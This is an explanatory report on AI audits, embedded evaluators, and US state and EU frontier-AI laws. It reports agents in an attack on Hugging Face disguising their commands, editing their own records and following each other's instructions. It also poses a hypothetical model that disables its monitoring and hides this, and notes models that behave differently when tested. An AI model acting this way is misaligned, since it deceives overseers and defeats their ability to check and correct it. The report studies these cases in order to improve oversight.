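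The investigators could not read all the material themselves, so they gave most of the analysis to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the attack. These agents made errors that the investigators sometimes took a while to notice, and METR can't rule out that the agents' account was deliberately misleading. Some of the evidence was also unreliable. In about 7% of the transcripts, an agent had made it look as though it ran a different command from the one it actually ran, although the cases METR found were small and obvious tests of the technique.

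METR took no payment from OpenAI, but it accepted about $400,000 worth of free use of OpenAI's models. Brundage and colleagues expect an entire level 1 audit to cost about that much, so their estimate may be too low for work on this scale.

OpenAI chose the dates that the investigation would cover and could remove any non-public information from the published report, apart from a general description of the terms. METR could state whether the removals mattered, and it reported that OpenAI had removed nothing important to METR's conclusions beyond what the report points out. METR stands by its conclusions, but admits that it considered whether a critical report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. An investigator with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about this.

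A routine auditor starts with a standard and checks a sample of the company's work against it, so they can easily miss a rare failure. Someone investigating an incident starts with a known failure and works back to its causes, which may lie in something no standard mentions, but can't tell from one incident how common such failures are. The investigator also has to secure the evidence before anyone loses or alters it, and in this case some of the agents under investigation had tried to edit their own records.

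The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR proposes that AI companies log incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth. Investigators would ask what drove the agents and how their training and working conditions produced that motive. Ideally, independent researchers would lead the investigations or at least review them.

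The August investigation fell short of this. An OpenAI researcher said the agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, which could explain why they followed one another's instructions, but the investigators' terms did not let them pursue this. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary with the same title as the report, adds that they could not examine OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in or the planned fixes. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* wanted OpenAI to give investigators the access and editorial independence that US air accident investigators have, or else a law forcing companies to accept such investigations after serious incidents.

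### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor with continuing access inside a developer, who can investigate before a model is finished or an accident happens. OpenAI tried a small version of this from 21 July to 11 August 2026, with one researcher each from METR and Redwood. They could study the internal code and documents of a system that monitors OpenAI's agents, but staff accompanied them and their OpenAI-issued devices never left the building. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators found several new vulnerabilities. OpenAI said it had fixed those that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary that OpenAI could redact. The evaluators had no independent right to reveal that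 it had done so.

On 12 September, Amodei pledged that Anthropic would give embedded evaluators access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to do the same.

Anthropic announced its first appointments on 15 October. Six METR employees now have company laptops, desks and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors (CNA, *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*). Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to a colleague, except about customers' data, legally privileged matters and model architecture. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the architecture because evaluators may also work for other companies. The six do not share their work with the rest of METR, including colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects.

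METR may publish its views on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can only demand the removal of information in narrow categories defined beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR alone in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can publish without permission. Those in the lowest, such as SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks, make narrow checks and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

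In Brundage and colleagues' terms, METR's position at Anthropic seems closest to level 2. Level 3 would require access to everything, including the architecture.

OpenAI followed on 16 November. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. METR will examine alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire will study the internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

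Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) sets out the clearest terms. Under those terms, six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, with access limited to what their questions require. They will investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors, and whether anyone would notice. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is the evidence for a conclusion, but can't ask it to remove a finding merely because it is unfavourable.

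OpenAI also has some control over what Apollo can report from conversations with employees. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a monitoring system was switched off for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours and misunderstandings, but it makes an employee's testimony much less useful when the company doesn't want to confirm it.

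Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that this access falls short of what Altman promised. He seems to be right, since an employee's general access is broader than a list of materials agreed for each question. Mowshowitz hopes the pilot will lead to fuller access. OpenAI presents the programme as support for its commitments under the White House Accord, a voluntary agreement that several AI companies signed in September.

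Anthropic requires its evaluators to hold no shares in the company and not to depend on it financially. OpenAI's rules provide for conflict-of-interest disclosures and cooling-off periods. METR's standard policy is to accept no payment for independent assessments like the Hugging Face investigation, but that policy doesn't bind the other three assessors. Brundage and colleagues want the field to move away from payment by the audited company before the field grows much further.

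### Staff, secrecy and speed

Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. A bank can't choose its examiners, and the number of people also differs. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs said in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents. His experience comes from security audits of large organisations, where two auditors may find real faults in the areas they reach but know nothing about the rest.

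Recruiting more auditors is difficult because many people with the right skills work for the developers or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would bar lead auditors from owning shares in the company they audit, but would let recent employees do narrow technical work under a lead auditor. They also suggest training academics. Ordinary independence rules are also hard to apply. In other fields, an auditor's independence comes into question once a single client provides 10% or 15% of its income, but a specialist firm whose income came equally from five frontier developers would get 20% from each.

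METR now has people inside both Anthropic and OpenAI. This lets it compare the two companies, but a blind spot in its methods could affect both assessments. Working inside both companies also makes secrecy harder, because developers fear that evaluators will carry ideas to their rivals. Technical tools may eventually help by letting an auditor test a model without seeing it, while the developer hosts the tests without seeing the questions. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried one such tool, though only on small systems not in commercial use.

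Some models can recognise a test and behave differently in it, so a good result may not predict how they behave in ordinary use.

Audits also go out of date quickly. An auditor might spend three weeks testing a model, and the developer might connect it to a new tool the day after the report appears. Brundage and colleagues propose listing on each certificate the model version and safeguards it covers, and downgrading the certificate automatically when any of them changes materially. But developers change their systems constantly, and nobody has yet agreed how large a change counts as material.

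## State laws in California, New York and Illinois

Evaluators now work inside Anthropic and OpenAI at the companies' invitation. From January 2028, Illinois will require every large frontier developer to hire an outside auditor once a year. The Illinois law builds on SB 53, which California enacted in September 2025, and on New York's RAISE Act, whose duties begin in January 2027. All three laws require developers to publish a safety framework, but only the Illinois law requires an audit of whether they follow it.

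### How SB 53 makes a company's promise binding

SB 53 covers companies that train a general-purpose model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. Most duties apply only to a "large frontier developer", which is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the full text.

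The law is about catastrophic risk, meaning the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. The model must have contributed by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

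SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework that describes its approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, the security of model weights and the risks of models it uses only internally. The law sets no minimum standard for any of these subjects. For example, a company must describe its approach to using third parties to assess its models, but it doesn't have to give those third parties any particular access.

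SB 53 makes a company's own framework enforceable, because the state's Attorney General can sue the company for failing to comply with it. Suppose a company commits in its framework to test for biological weapons risk every three months, then skips a test. Without the law, it would risk only its reputation, but SB 53 also exposes it to a civil penalty of up to $1 million, depending on how serious the violation is. The company also cannot legally claim that it did the test, because the law prohibits materially false statements about compliance. A company can defend a false statement as reasonable and made in good faith, but SB 53 provides no such defence for breaking the framework itself.

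The company can still change the promise, but it must publish any material change within 30 days, with a justification. Nobody has to approve the change. SB 53 would have allowed Anthropic to move from testing every three months to every six, as it did in 2024, if it published its reasons. The law imposes both duties that Coglianese and Lazer recommend, to make a plan and to carry it out, but it lacks the approval step that Braithwaite wanted.

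The $1 million penalty is also small. It is 0.2% of a year's revenue for a company that only just counts as large, so paying it could be cheaper than delaying a release. Smaller frontier developers must publish basic information about each new model and report serious incidents, but the penalty clause covers only large developers.

### What counts as an incident

Frontier developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The law defines four kinds of incident:

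- theft of, tampering with or unauthorised access to a model's weights that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk (this excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour).

The first three require actual harm, usually a death or injury. The attack on Hugging Face caused no known injuries, so it would probably have to qualify under the fourth. Some of the agents disguised their commands and tried to edit their own records, so OpenAI may have had to report the attack. But a lawyer could argue that the deception was crude and did not materially raise the risk of a catastrophe. A state that wants warning of near misses would need a broader definition.

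Large developers must also send the Office of Emergency Services summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they choose. These summaries and the incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. The public will see only an anonymised annual report on incidents, starting in January 2027.

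Employees can help fill this gap. SB 53 prohibits developers from punishing staff responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents if they report a serious danger or a breach of the law. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a punishment, the company has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same without the report. Employees whose jobs don't involve managing these risks have to rely on California's general whistleblower law.

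### "Trust but verify"

In November 2026 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report on how California should put SB 53 into practice. The report presents the law as a response to a dilemma in which legislators may lock in rules that don't work if they act too early, but may act too late if they wait for proof. SB 53 lets companies design their own safeguards and makes them disclose evidence that can inform later laws.

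Singer and colleagues say that much depends on decisions California has yet to make, such as which companies to cover, how detailed the frameworks should be and how officials should sort through incident reports. The law requires California's Department of Technology to recommend updates every year, starting by January 2027, to the definitions that determine which companies are covered. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify which companies those are, a point on which New York City's hiring law failed badly.

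SB 53 gives California limited means to verify what developers say. The law gives officials documents to read and lets the Attorney General sue, but it doesn't require audits or give inspectors the right to enter a developer's offices. If a company falsely reported that it had tested a model, officials would usually need a whistleblower to find out. Singer and colleagues themselves want California to strengthen its capacity to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They are also close to the people they write about. Since working on the report, one contributor has joined the Office of Emergency Services and another has joined Anthropic.

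### New York registers developers and tests public models

The RAISE Act resembles SB 53 but gives developers less time to report incidents. Engadget's *New York will independently test AI models* reports that large developers must register with the state by 1 January 2027. From then on they must publish frameworks and transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Registration gives the state a list of companies that accept they are covered, which SB 53 does not provide.

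In November 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul launched what Engadget calls the country's first state-run AI testing programme. A research centre at Binghamton University will test advanced systems and study their risks, with more than 80 scientists and computing power from Empire AI, a $500 million public-private partnership. The testers will not depend on fees from developers.

But they can study only what companies disclose publicly. The RAISE Act will lead to more published material, but it won't give the centre access to unreleased models. The centre could not, for example, have tested the internal OpenAI model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's embedded evaluators have wider access than New York's independent testers, but that access depends on the company's consent.

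### Illinois adds a compulsory audit

The Illinois legislature passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, by 110 votes to 0 in the House and 52 to 5 in the Senate, according to MeriTalk. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026. DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) describes it as very similar in scope and substance to the California and New York laws, apart from the audit. The Illinois law has the same computing power and revenue thresholds as California's, and requires a framework to cover the same ten subjects.

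Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as part of a shift from relying on companies' own documents to independent verification.

The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the part of the Act that covers frameworks, transparency reports and truthful statements. Since the developer must follow its own framework, the auditor has to compare the developer's conduct with its promises. The duty to report incidents to the state is in a different part of the Act, so the auditor doesn't have to check whether the developer met the 72-hour deadline, but it can check whether the developer followed the incident procedures in its framework.

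Illinois requires audits to be "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices". That phrase has a fairly settled meaning for company accounts but not for frontier AI. According to the Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, the only generally recognised framework for managing AI risk in the United States is a voluntary one that a federal standards institute published in 2023. Two competent auditors could therefore do very different amounts of work and both claim to have met the standard.

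The auditor must have shown competence and have experience employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer can have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit but can't make the fee depend on the result.

These rules prohibit an openly corrupt bargain, but the developer still picks the auditor and decides whether to hire it again, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. Suppose an auditor earns $500,000 a year from a developer and expects to keep the work for five years if it is lenient, so $2.5 million is at stake. If a false report has a 5% chance of being exposed, an auditor that cares only about money would report honestly only if exposure would cost it more than $50 million ($2.5 million divided by 0.05).

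The Illinois Act does little to make a bad audit more likely to be discovered or more damaging to the auditor. Unlike Gujarat's reform, it doesn't provide for a second team to re-check the work, and its penalties apply to developers, not auditors. A lead auditor must sign the report, which names everyone who worked on it and describes the method, so a bad audit could damage careers. That may be enough to deter bad audits by a firm with a valuable reputation, but the Act doesn't require auditors to have such a reputation.

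The developer must show the auditor everything "reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of its published documents. But it can require the auditor to work on its premises, and it can restrict copying and note-taking. These precautions make sense for protecting model weights and trade secrets, but an auditor without notes will find it harder to defend a critical conclusion later.

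### One company's year under the Illinois law

Suppose a developer earned $2 billion in 2027 and has trained a model above the computing threshold. On 1 January 2028 it must have a framework on its website. In the framework, the company promises to test each new model for biological weapons risk before release and to test its internal models every three months. The company must also have a current disclosure statement on file with the state's emergency management agency and pay its share of the agency's costs. The disclosure duty begins a year earlier than the framework duty, and each day without a statement can cost the company $1,000.

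In February the company hires an auditor. At the end of March it sends the agency its first quarterly summary of the risks from internal use. In April it releases a new model and publishes a transparency report with a summary of its risk assessments. The published summary doesn't mention that a team skipped one of the biological tests because it was short of time.

In June the company decides that testing its internal models every three months is too much work and changes the interval to six months. It publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. From then on, the auditor has to assess the company against the less demanding six-month commitment.

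At 9 a.m. on 7 August, a company's staff find good evidence that, during ordinary work, a model disabled the software monitoring it and hid this from them. If this materially increases catastrophic risk, the company must tell the agency and the Attorney General by 9 a.m. on 10 August. The company reports on 14 August because its lawyers spent a week debating whether the risk had increased.

The auditor delivers its report on 1 October. It concludes that the company "substantially complied", but calls the missing biological test a material deviation and recommends a checklist to prevent a repeat. It doesn't criticise the new six-month interval, because the company may set its own. By 31 October the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the agency and the Attorney General.

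The Attorney General has to bring a case to penalize the company over the audit report's findings, and could seek up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. If a court treated the missing test as the first violation and the late incident report as the second, the company would owe at most $4 million, or 0.2% of its 2027 revenue. Members of the public can't sue under the Act.

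This is a better outcome than in California, where the same company's missing test might have gone unnoticed. But although the Act requires the company to retain an auditor every year, it sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so a difficult audit could drag on while the company releases more models.

The redactions could also hide too much. Companies are allowed to remove trade secrets and material that could harm security or public safety if published, but must explain what kind of information they removed. The clause on officials' access to the report also refers to a version "with redactions". However, another part of the Act protects unredacted reports held by officials from disclosure, which suggests that legislators expected officials to obtain them. If the agency sees only what the public sees, it will have trouble judging whether the auditor did a good job.

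### California's lists of auditors

On 9 September 2026, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed two laws about AI auditors, neither of which requires developers to have an audit. SB 813 creates a category of state-designated auditor, the independent verification organization (IVO), and AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors.

SB 813 (reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026) gives California's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to develop criteria for designating IVOs and procedures for suspending or removing them. Applicants will have to show their expertise and explain their methods. They must not be controlled by the companies they assess, but they may accept market-rate fees from them as long as the fees don't depend on the results. The agency must also convene standards working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

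AB 1405 applies more widely (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). From 1 January 2029, anyone who sells or carries out audits of an AI company's internal controls for compliance with state law must register. A registered auditor must describe its methods and standards, and must tell the audited company about any gaps in the evidence. The agency can remove an auditor that breaks the rules, after giving it a chance to correct the violation, and can refer the case to the Attorney General.

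The conflict-of-interest rules are more detailed than those in Illinois. An auditor may not:

- audit its own earlier work for the company
- accept an audit if a financial, business or employment tie would be likely to impair its independence
- assign someone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the company on the matters under audit
- let staff seek or negotiate a job with the company while they are auditing it.

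An earlier version of the bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final version has no waiting period, so an auditor can apply for a job there within days of finishing a favourable report. A long ban would have made it even harder to recruit auditors, but legislators could have shortened the ban instead of removing it.

Licensed accountants can follow their profession's own independence rules instead of the list above, and California's accountancy board investigates complaints about them. This spares accounting firms a second set of rules, but the profession's rules were not written for AI audits.

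Registration is more like a directory listing than accreditation, because the agency doesn't have to test applicants or inspect their work. It may investigate after a complaint, whereas America's accounting watchdog inspects the largest audit firms every year. Designation under SB 813 should be more demanding, but how much more depends on criteria that don't exist yet.

Illinois requires frontier audits but has no process for approving auditors. California has created such a process without making frontier audits compulsory. The two laws could work together if Illinois officials or developers start to prefer IVOs as auditors. But the first Illinois audits can begin a year before California's registry has to open, and the Illinois Act doesn't require auditors to be on another state's list.

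Virginia may add a third scheme. Its HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study the licensing of IVOs and recommend a law. The Transparency Coalition, an advocacy group that advised legislators on the Illinois and California measures, expects Virginia to consider a licensing bill in early 2027.

### How SB 813 lost its protection from lawsuits

An early version of SB 813, from March 2025, would have let California's Attorney General designate private bodies, then called multistakeholder regulatory organizations, to certify AI models and applications. If a certified product injured someone, the certificate would have been a defence against a claim for damages unless the developer's misconduct was intentional.

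The bill's supporters were offering developers protection from ruinous lawsuits over accidents if they submitted to outside checks and met a standard of "heightened care". Such a scheme could attract companies that no law requires to have an audit. It could also attract less careful companies, which have the most to fear from lawsuits and are usually hard to attract to voluntary schemes.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), called this an "immunity shield" and set out the case against it. Companies take care partly because they may have to pay for the harm they cause, and immunity weakens that motive. It also leaves injured people to bear losses that weren't their fault. The analysis pointed out that applicants would audit their own independence from the industry, and that the Attorney General could not modify an applicant's plan. The bill's sponsor,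 an organisation called Fathom, hoped to become a certifier. Opponents included groups that seldom agree, such as the state's Chamber of Commerce and its association of consumer lawyers.

Competition between certifiers would have made these problems worse. A certificate that blocked lawsuits could be worth far more to a developer than its fee, so the certifier with the easiest standards might have attracted the most clients. The bill let the Attorney General revoke a certifier's designation if a product it had certified caused significant harm, but that would have come after the harm was done.

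CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records how legislators weakened the protection in stages. In the next version, a certificate created only a "rebuttable presumption" that the developer had taken reasonable care. Later drafts dropped the presumption and had a new state commission designate IVOs. Legislators then replaced the commission with the Government Operations Agency. In the final law, an audit carried out to an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

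Suppose a certified medical program recommends ten times the correct dose and a patient sues. Under the first version, the developer could have produced its certificate and won, unless the patient proved intentional misconduct. Under the second, the court would have assumed that the developer had been careful, but the patient could have overcome that assumption with emails showing that engineers ignored warnings. Under the final law, the audit is one piece of evidence among others, and it could help the patient if the auditor had found a fault that the developer didn't fix.

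The change removed the bill's worst feature, but also its main incentive for developers to take part. A developer may still want an audit to impress customers or to have evidence to show a jury. It is uncertain whether these reasons will persuade many companies to hire an IVO, particularly since an unfavourable report could be used against them. The Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic investor, was among the supporters of the final approach and praised the amended bill and AB 1405 as complementary.

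### The laws compared

| Law | Who writes the standard | Who checks | Who picks and pays the checker | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | The developer, on ten listed subjects | State officials, from the developer's reports | No outside checker required | Civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | The developer | State officials; a state research centre tests public models | The state sets up the centre | Incident report within 72 hours; civil penalties |
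| Illinois SB 315 | The developer, on the same ten subjects | An outside auditor every year | The developer | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million per violation |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The state sets criteria for auditors, drawing on existing standards | A designated or registered auditor, if a company hires one | Usually the developer | The auditor can lose its status; an audit can be evidence in court |

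### Cost, weak promises and conflicting rules

The direct cost of an audit is a weak argument against the Illinois law. A level 2 audit, as Brundage and colleagues describe it, would start at about $1 million, less than 0.2% of annual revenue for even the smallest company required to buy one. An audit also takes engineers' time and carries some risk of leaks, but smaller companies are exempt.

Fees could be a bigger burden for auditors. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that administering AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025). That estimate was for an earlier version of the bill, and the fees will depend on how many auditors register. If 20 auditors shared the full cost equally, each would owe $250,000 to $500,000 a year. A large accounting firm could pay that easily,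 but a non-profit such as METR might not be able to, and non-profits have done much of the best work so far. Legislators could keep the fees affordable for non-profits by covering part of the cost from general taxes or by basing fees on an auditor's size.

Weak frameworks are a more serious problem, because all three laws let developers write the promises that the state enforces. In the example above, the Illinois auditor could do nothing about the change from three months to six.

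Defenders of the laws can reasonably reply that companies must publish their frameworks and justify material changes, so critics and legislators can see when a company weakens a promise. Singer and colleagues also expect the laws to produce evidence for stricter rules later, and don't claim that regulation should stop at SB 53. This reply depends on somebody using the evidence. Because the frameworks are hard to compare, that would mostly be legislators and specialist groups, not customers.

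Requiring state approval of each framework would address the problem more directly, but officials would need enough expertise to judge the frameworks quickly. The Congo Basin's forest administrations took years to approve logging plans, and a frontier developer may release several models in that time. An easier improvement would be to let auditors comment on whether a framework is adequate, not only on whether the company followed it. Officials could then see where the promises were weakest without approving each framework themselves.

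Lawyers disagree about whether the state laws conflict. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe an "emerging patchwork" of state AI laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the California, New York and Illinois laws "substantially harmonized". It says they amount to a national standard in practice because developers offer the same models across the country.

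For these three laws, the second description seems more accurate. A company can meet both incident deadlines by reporting within 72 hours, and it can use much of the same framework in all three states. The remaining burden is mostly duplication, such as separate filings and fees. California and Illinois let officials accept compliance with an equivalent federal law in place of some or all of the state duties. Illinois requires any federal substitute to include independent audits at least as strict as its own, so a federal law that only required companies to publish a framework wouldn't qualify.

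More serious differences could still develop as officials interpret the laws. California might decide that an attack like the one on Hugging Face is a critical safety incident while Illinois decides it isn't, even though their definitions are nearly identical. Virginia might license auditors whom California refuses to designate. Companies cite this possibility when they ask Congress to override state law, but officials could avoid many of the differences by sharing guidance and accepting one another's audits.

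## The European Union's AI Act and its code of practice

A developer that offers its models in Europe also has to comply with the European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce severe risks, but leaves most of the detail to documents outside the law. For now, the main one is a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with the industry's help. Formal technical standards are meant to follow. This is co-regulation, whereas the American state laws mostly leave each developer to write its own rules.

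### From the Act to the code

Much of the Act concerns particular uses of AI, such as ranking job applicants, but a separate chapter covers general-purpose models. Anyone who puts such a model on the European market must document it, have a policy for obeying copyright law and publish a summary of the training data.

Further duties apply to models "with systemic risk", meaning those capable enough to cause large-scale harm. The Act presumes this of any model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and the European Commission can add smaller models. The developer must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and mitigate its systemic risks. It must also report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* concludes that the EU regime covers more models, more risks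 and more kinds of harm than any American state law.

The Act doesn't specify which tests a developer should run or how much risk is acceptable. The code of practice gives more detail, in chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter is relevant only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a company that signs can show that it complies with the Act by following the code, which should mean less paperwork and more legal certainty. The Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a company that declines has the same legal duties but must show by other means that it meets them.

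The code isn't legally binding, even on companies that sign it. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that it is meant only as guidance on existing duties until standards for these companies are published. If a signatory skips a test that the code calls for, the Commission can't fine it merely for departing from the code, but the company can no longer use the code to prove that it assessed the risk properly. It would have to defend its own method, as would a company that never signed.

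A harmonised standard, which a European standards body writes at the Commission's request, gives companies stronger protection. A company that follows one gets a "presumption of conformity", which means officials must assume it meets the duties the standard covers unless they can show otherwise.

### Who wrote the code and who signed it

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists the nine who led the safety chapter, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the former member of the European Parliament Marietje Schaake, and Markus Anderljung, who had argued in "Frontier AI Regulation" that self-regulation was unlikely to be enough. The drafting took nine months and involved nearly 1,000 participants, according to Hill's *EU publishes General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*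 (2025).

The code became less prescriptive during drafting. The third draft, which the European Commission (2025) published in March, dropped the key performance indicators and stated that none should be expected in the final version. Such indicators could have given officials something definite to check. Without them, much depends on words such as "appropriate" and "adequate", which caused meat inspectors in the United States so much trouble.

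Campaigners and companies both criticised the code. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, which monitor lobbying, complained in 2025 that model developers had better access to the drafters than civil society groups did. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, did little to counter that impression when she recommended the code to companies as "co-designed by AI stakeholders" and "aligned with their needs", IAPP reported. Meta, by contrast, said the code created legal uncertainty and went well beyond the Act. Dozens of European companies, including the French developer Mistral, asked the EU to pause parts of the Act for two years.

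Mistral signed the code anyway. The Commission lists 21 companies that have signed all of it, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba aren't on the list.

Voluntary schemes often fail because the least careful companies stay out. That matters less for the code of practice, because a company that refuses to sign it is still bound by the Act. But the Commission then has to evaluate the company's own method of complying, which takes more staff time.

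### What the safety chapter requires

A company that signs the code must write a safety and security framework and apply it to each model. The company looks for systemic risks, analyses them and decides whether they are acceptable. According to ALLAI (2025), four kinds of risk always need particular attention: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. For each risk it identifies, the company must write scenarios of how the harm could happen.

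The company may develop, release or use a model only if it judges the risks acceptable. The Future of Life Institute (2025), an advocacy group that grades AI companies on safety, calls this a "go/no-go" decision. The company must also assign responsibility for systemic risk at every level of the organisation, and state which kinds of attacker its security is meant to stop.

These requirements are firmer than California's, which only make a company describe its approach. But the company still defines the capability levels at which it will act and decides what risk is acceptable. METR (2025) has published a sample framework that anyone may copy, with headings for these decisions and for estimates of when models will reach higher risk levels. A company could fill in every heading and still set its thresholds too high. Unlike an auditor in Illinois, however, the Commission can object that the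 thresholds are inadequate under the Act.

The framework covers the company's general approach. For each model, the company must also produce a model report, which applies the framework to that model and explains why the company considers the risks acceptable. Both documents go to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, but the public gets much less. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*, companies should publish summaries of the two documents where this is needed to reduce risks, and a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one can be exempt.

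The code also requires qualified, independent outsiders to evaluate a model, with two exceptions that the Future of Life Institute summarises:

- The company has already shown that the model is comparably safe.
- The company made reasonable efforts to find evaluators but couldn't.

The first exception should rarely help a company with its most capable new model, which will usually have abilities that earlier models lacked. The second is more worrying, because qualified evaluators are scarce and several developers may want them at once. It could also benefit a company that makes little effort to find an evaluator, so much depends on how strictly the AI Office interprets "reasonable efforts".

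Evaluators must get enough access to evaluate the model properly. This can include access to its written reasoning, its internal activity and a version with the fewest safety measures.

Meta's complaint has some merit on outside evaluation because, as CSIS points out, the text of the Act doesn't mandate it. Virkkunen nevertheless calls it an obligation under the Act for very capable models, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The two positions can be partly reconciled if a developer can't adequately assess the risks of such a model by itself. But a company that hasn't signed the code could argue that its internal tests are good enough, and no court has settled the question.

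### One model from notification to release

Suppose that on 1 March 2027 a company that has signed the code settles on a training run of 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations for its first model above the threshold. It now knows that the model will cross the threshold, so it has two weeks to notify the Commission. If it does so on 15 March, it must finish its framework within four weeks, by 12 April, and send the AI Office a copy within five working days of approving it.

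During training, the company runs quick tests at the stages set in its framework. In June, one test suggests that the model is better than expected at explaining a step in growing a dangerous virus, so the company brings forward its full biological evaluation. It can't use the first exception to the requirement for outside evaluation, because it has no earlier model for comparison. It advertises for evaluators and hires two teams.

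In August, one of the teams finds a way around the filter that blocks questions about viruses. The company fixes the filter and repeats the test. Its managers then decide that the remaining risk is acceptable, and the company releases the model on 20 September. It sends its model report and the evaluators' reports to the AI Office the same day.

The company doesn't have to wait for the AI Office to approve the report. If officials read it in October and find the biological tests inadequate, customers will already have been using the model for weeks. The Commission could order the company to reduce the risk or withdraw the model, but somebody might already have misused it. If the company had published the model's weights, withdrawing the model could not recover the copies people had downloaded.

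After release, the company must monitor how people use the model and keep the report up to date. If someone steals the model's weights, the company has five days to report the theft under the code, compared with California's usual 15 days for a critical safety incident.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models began to apply on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. For models that were already on the market, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

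The Commission can now demand information, obtain access to a model to run its own tests, and order a company to reduce risks. It can fine a company up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). A company with a turnover of €2 billion could be fined up to €60 million, while the developer of similar size in the Illinois example faced at most $4 million for two violations.

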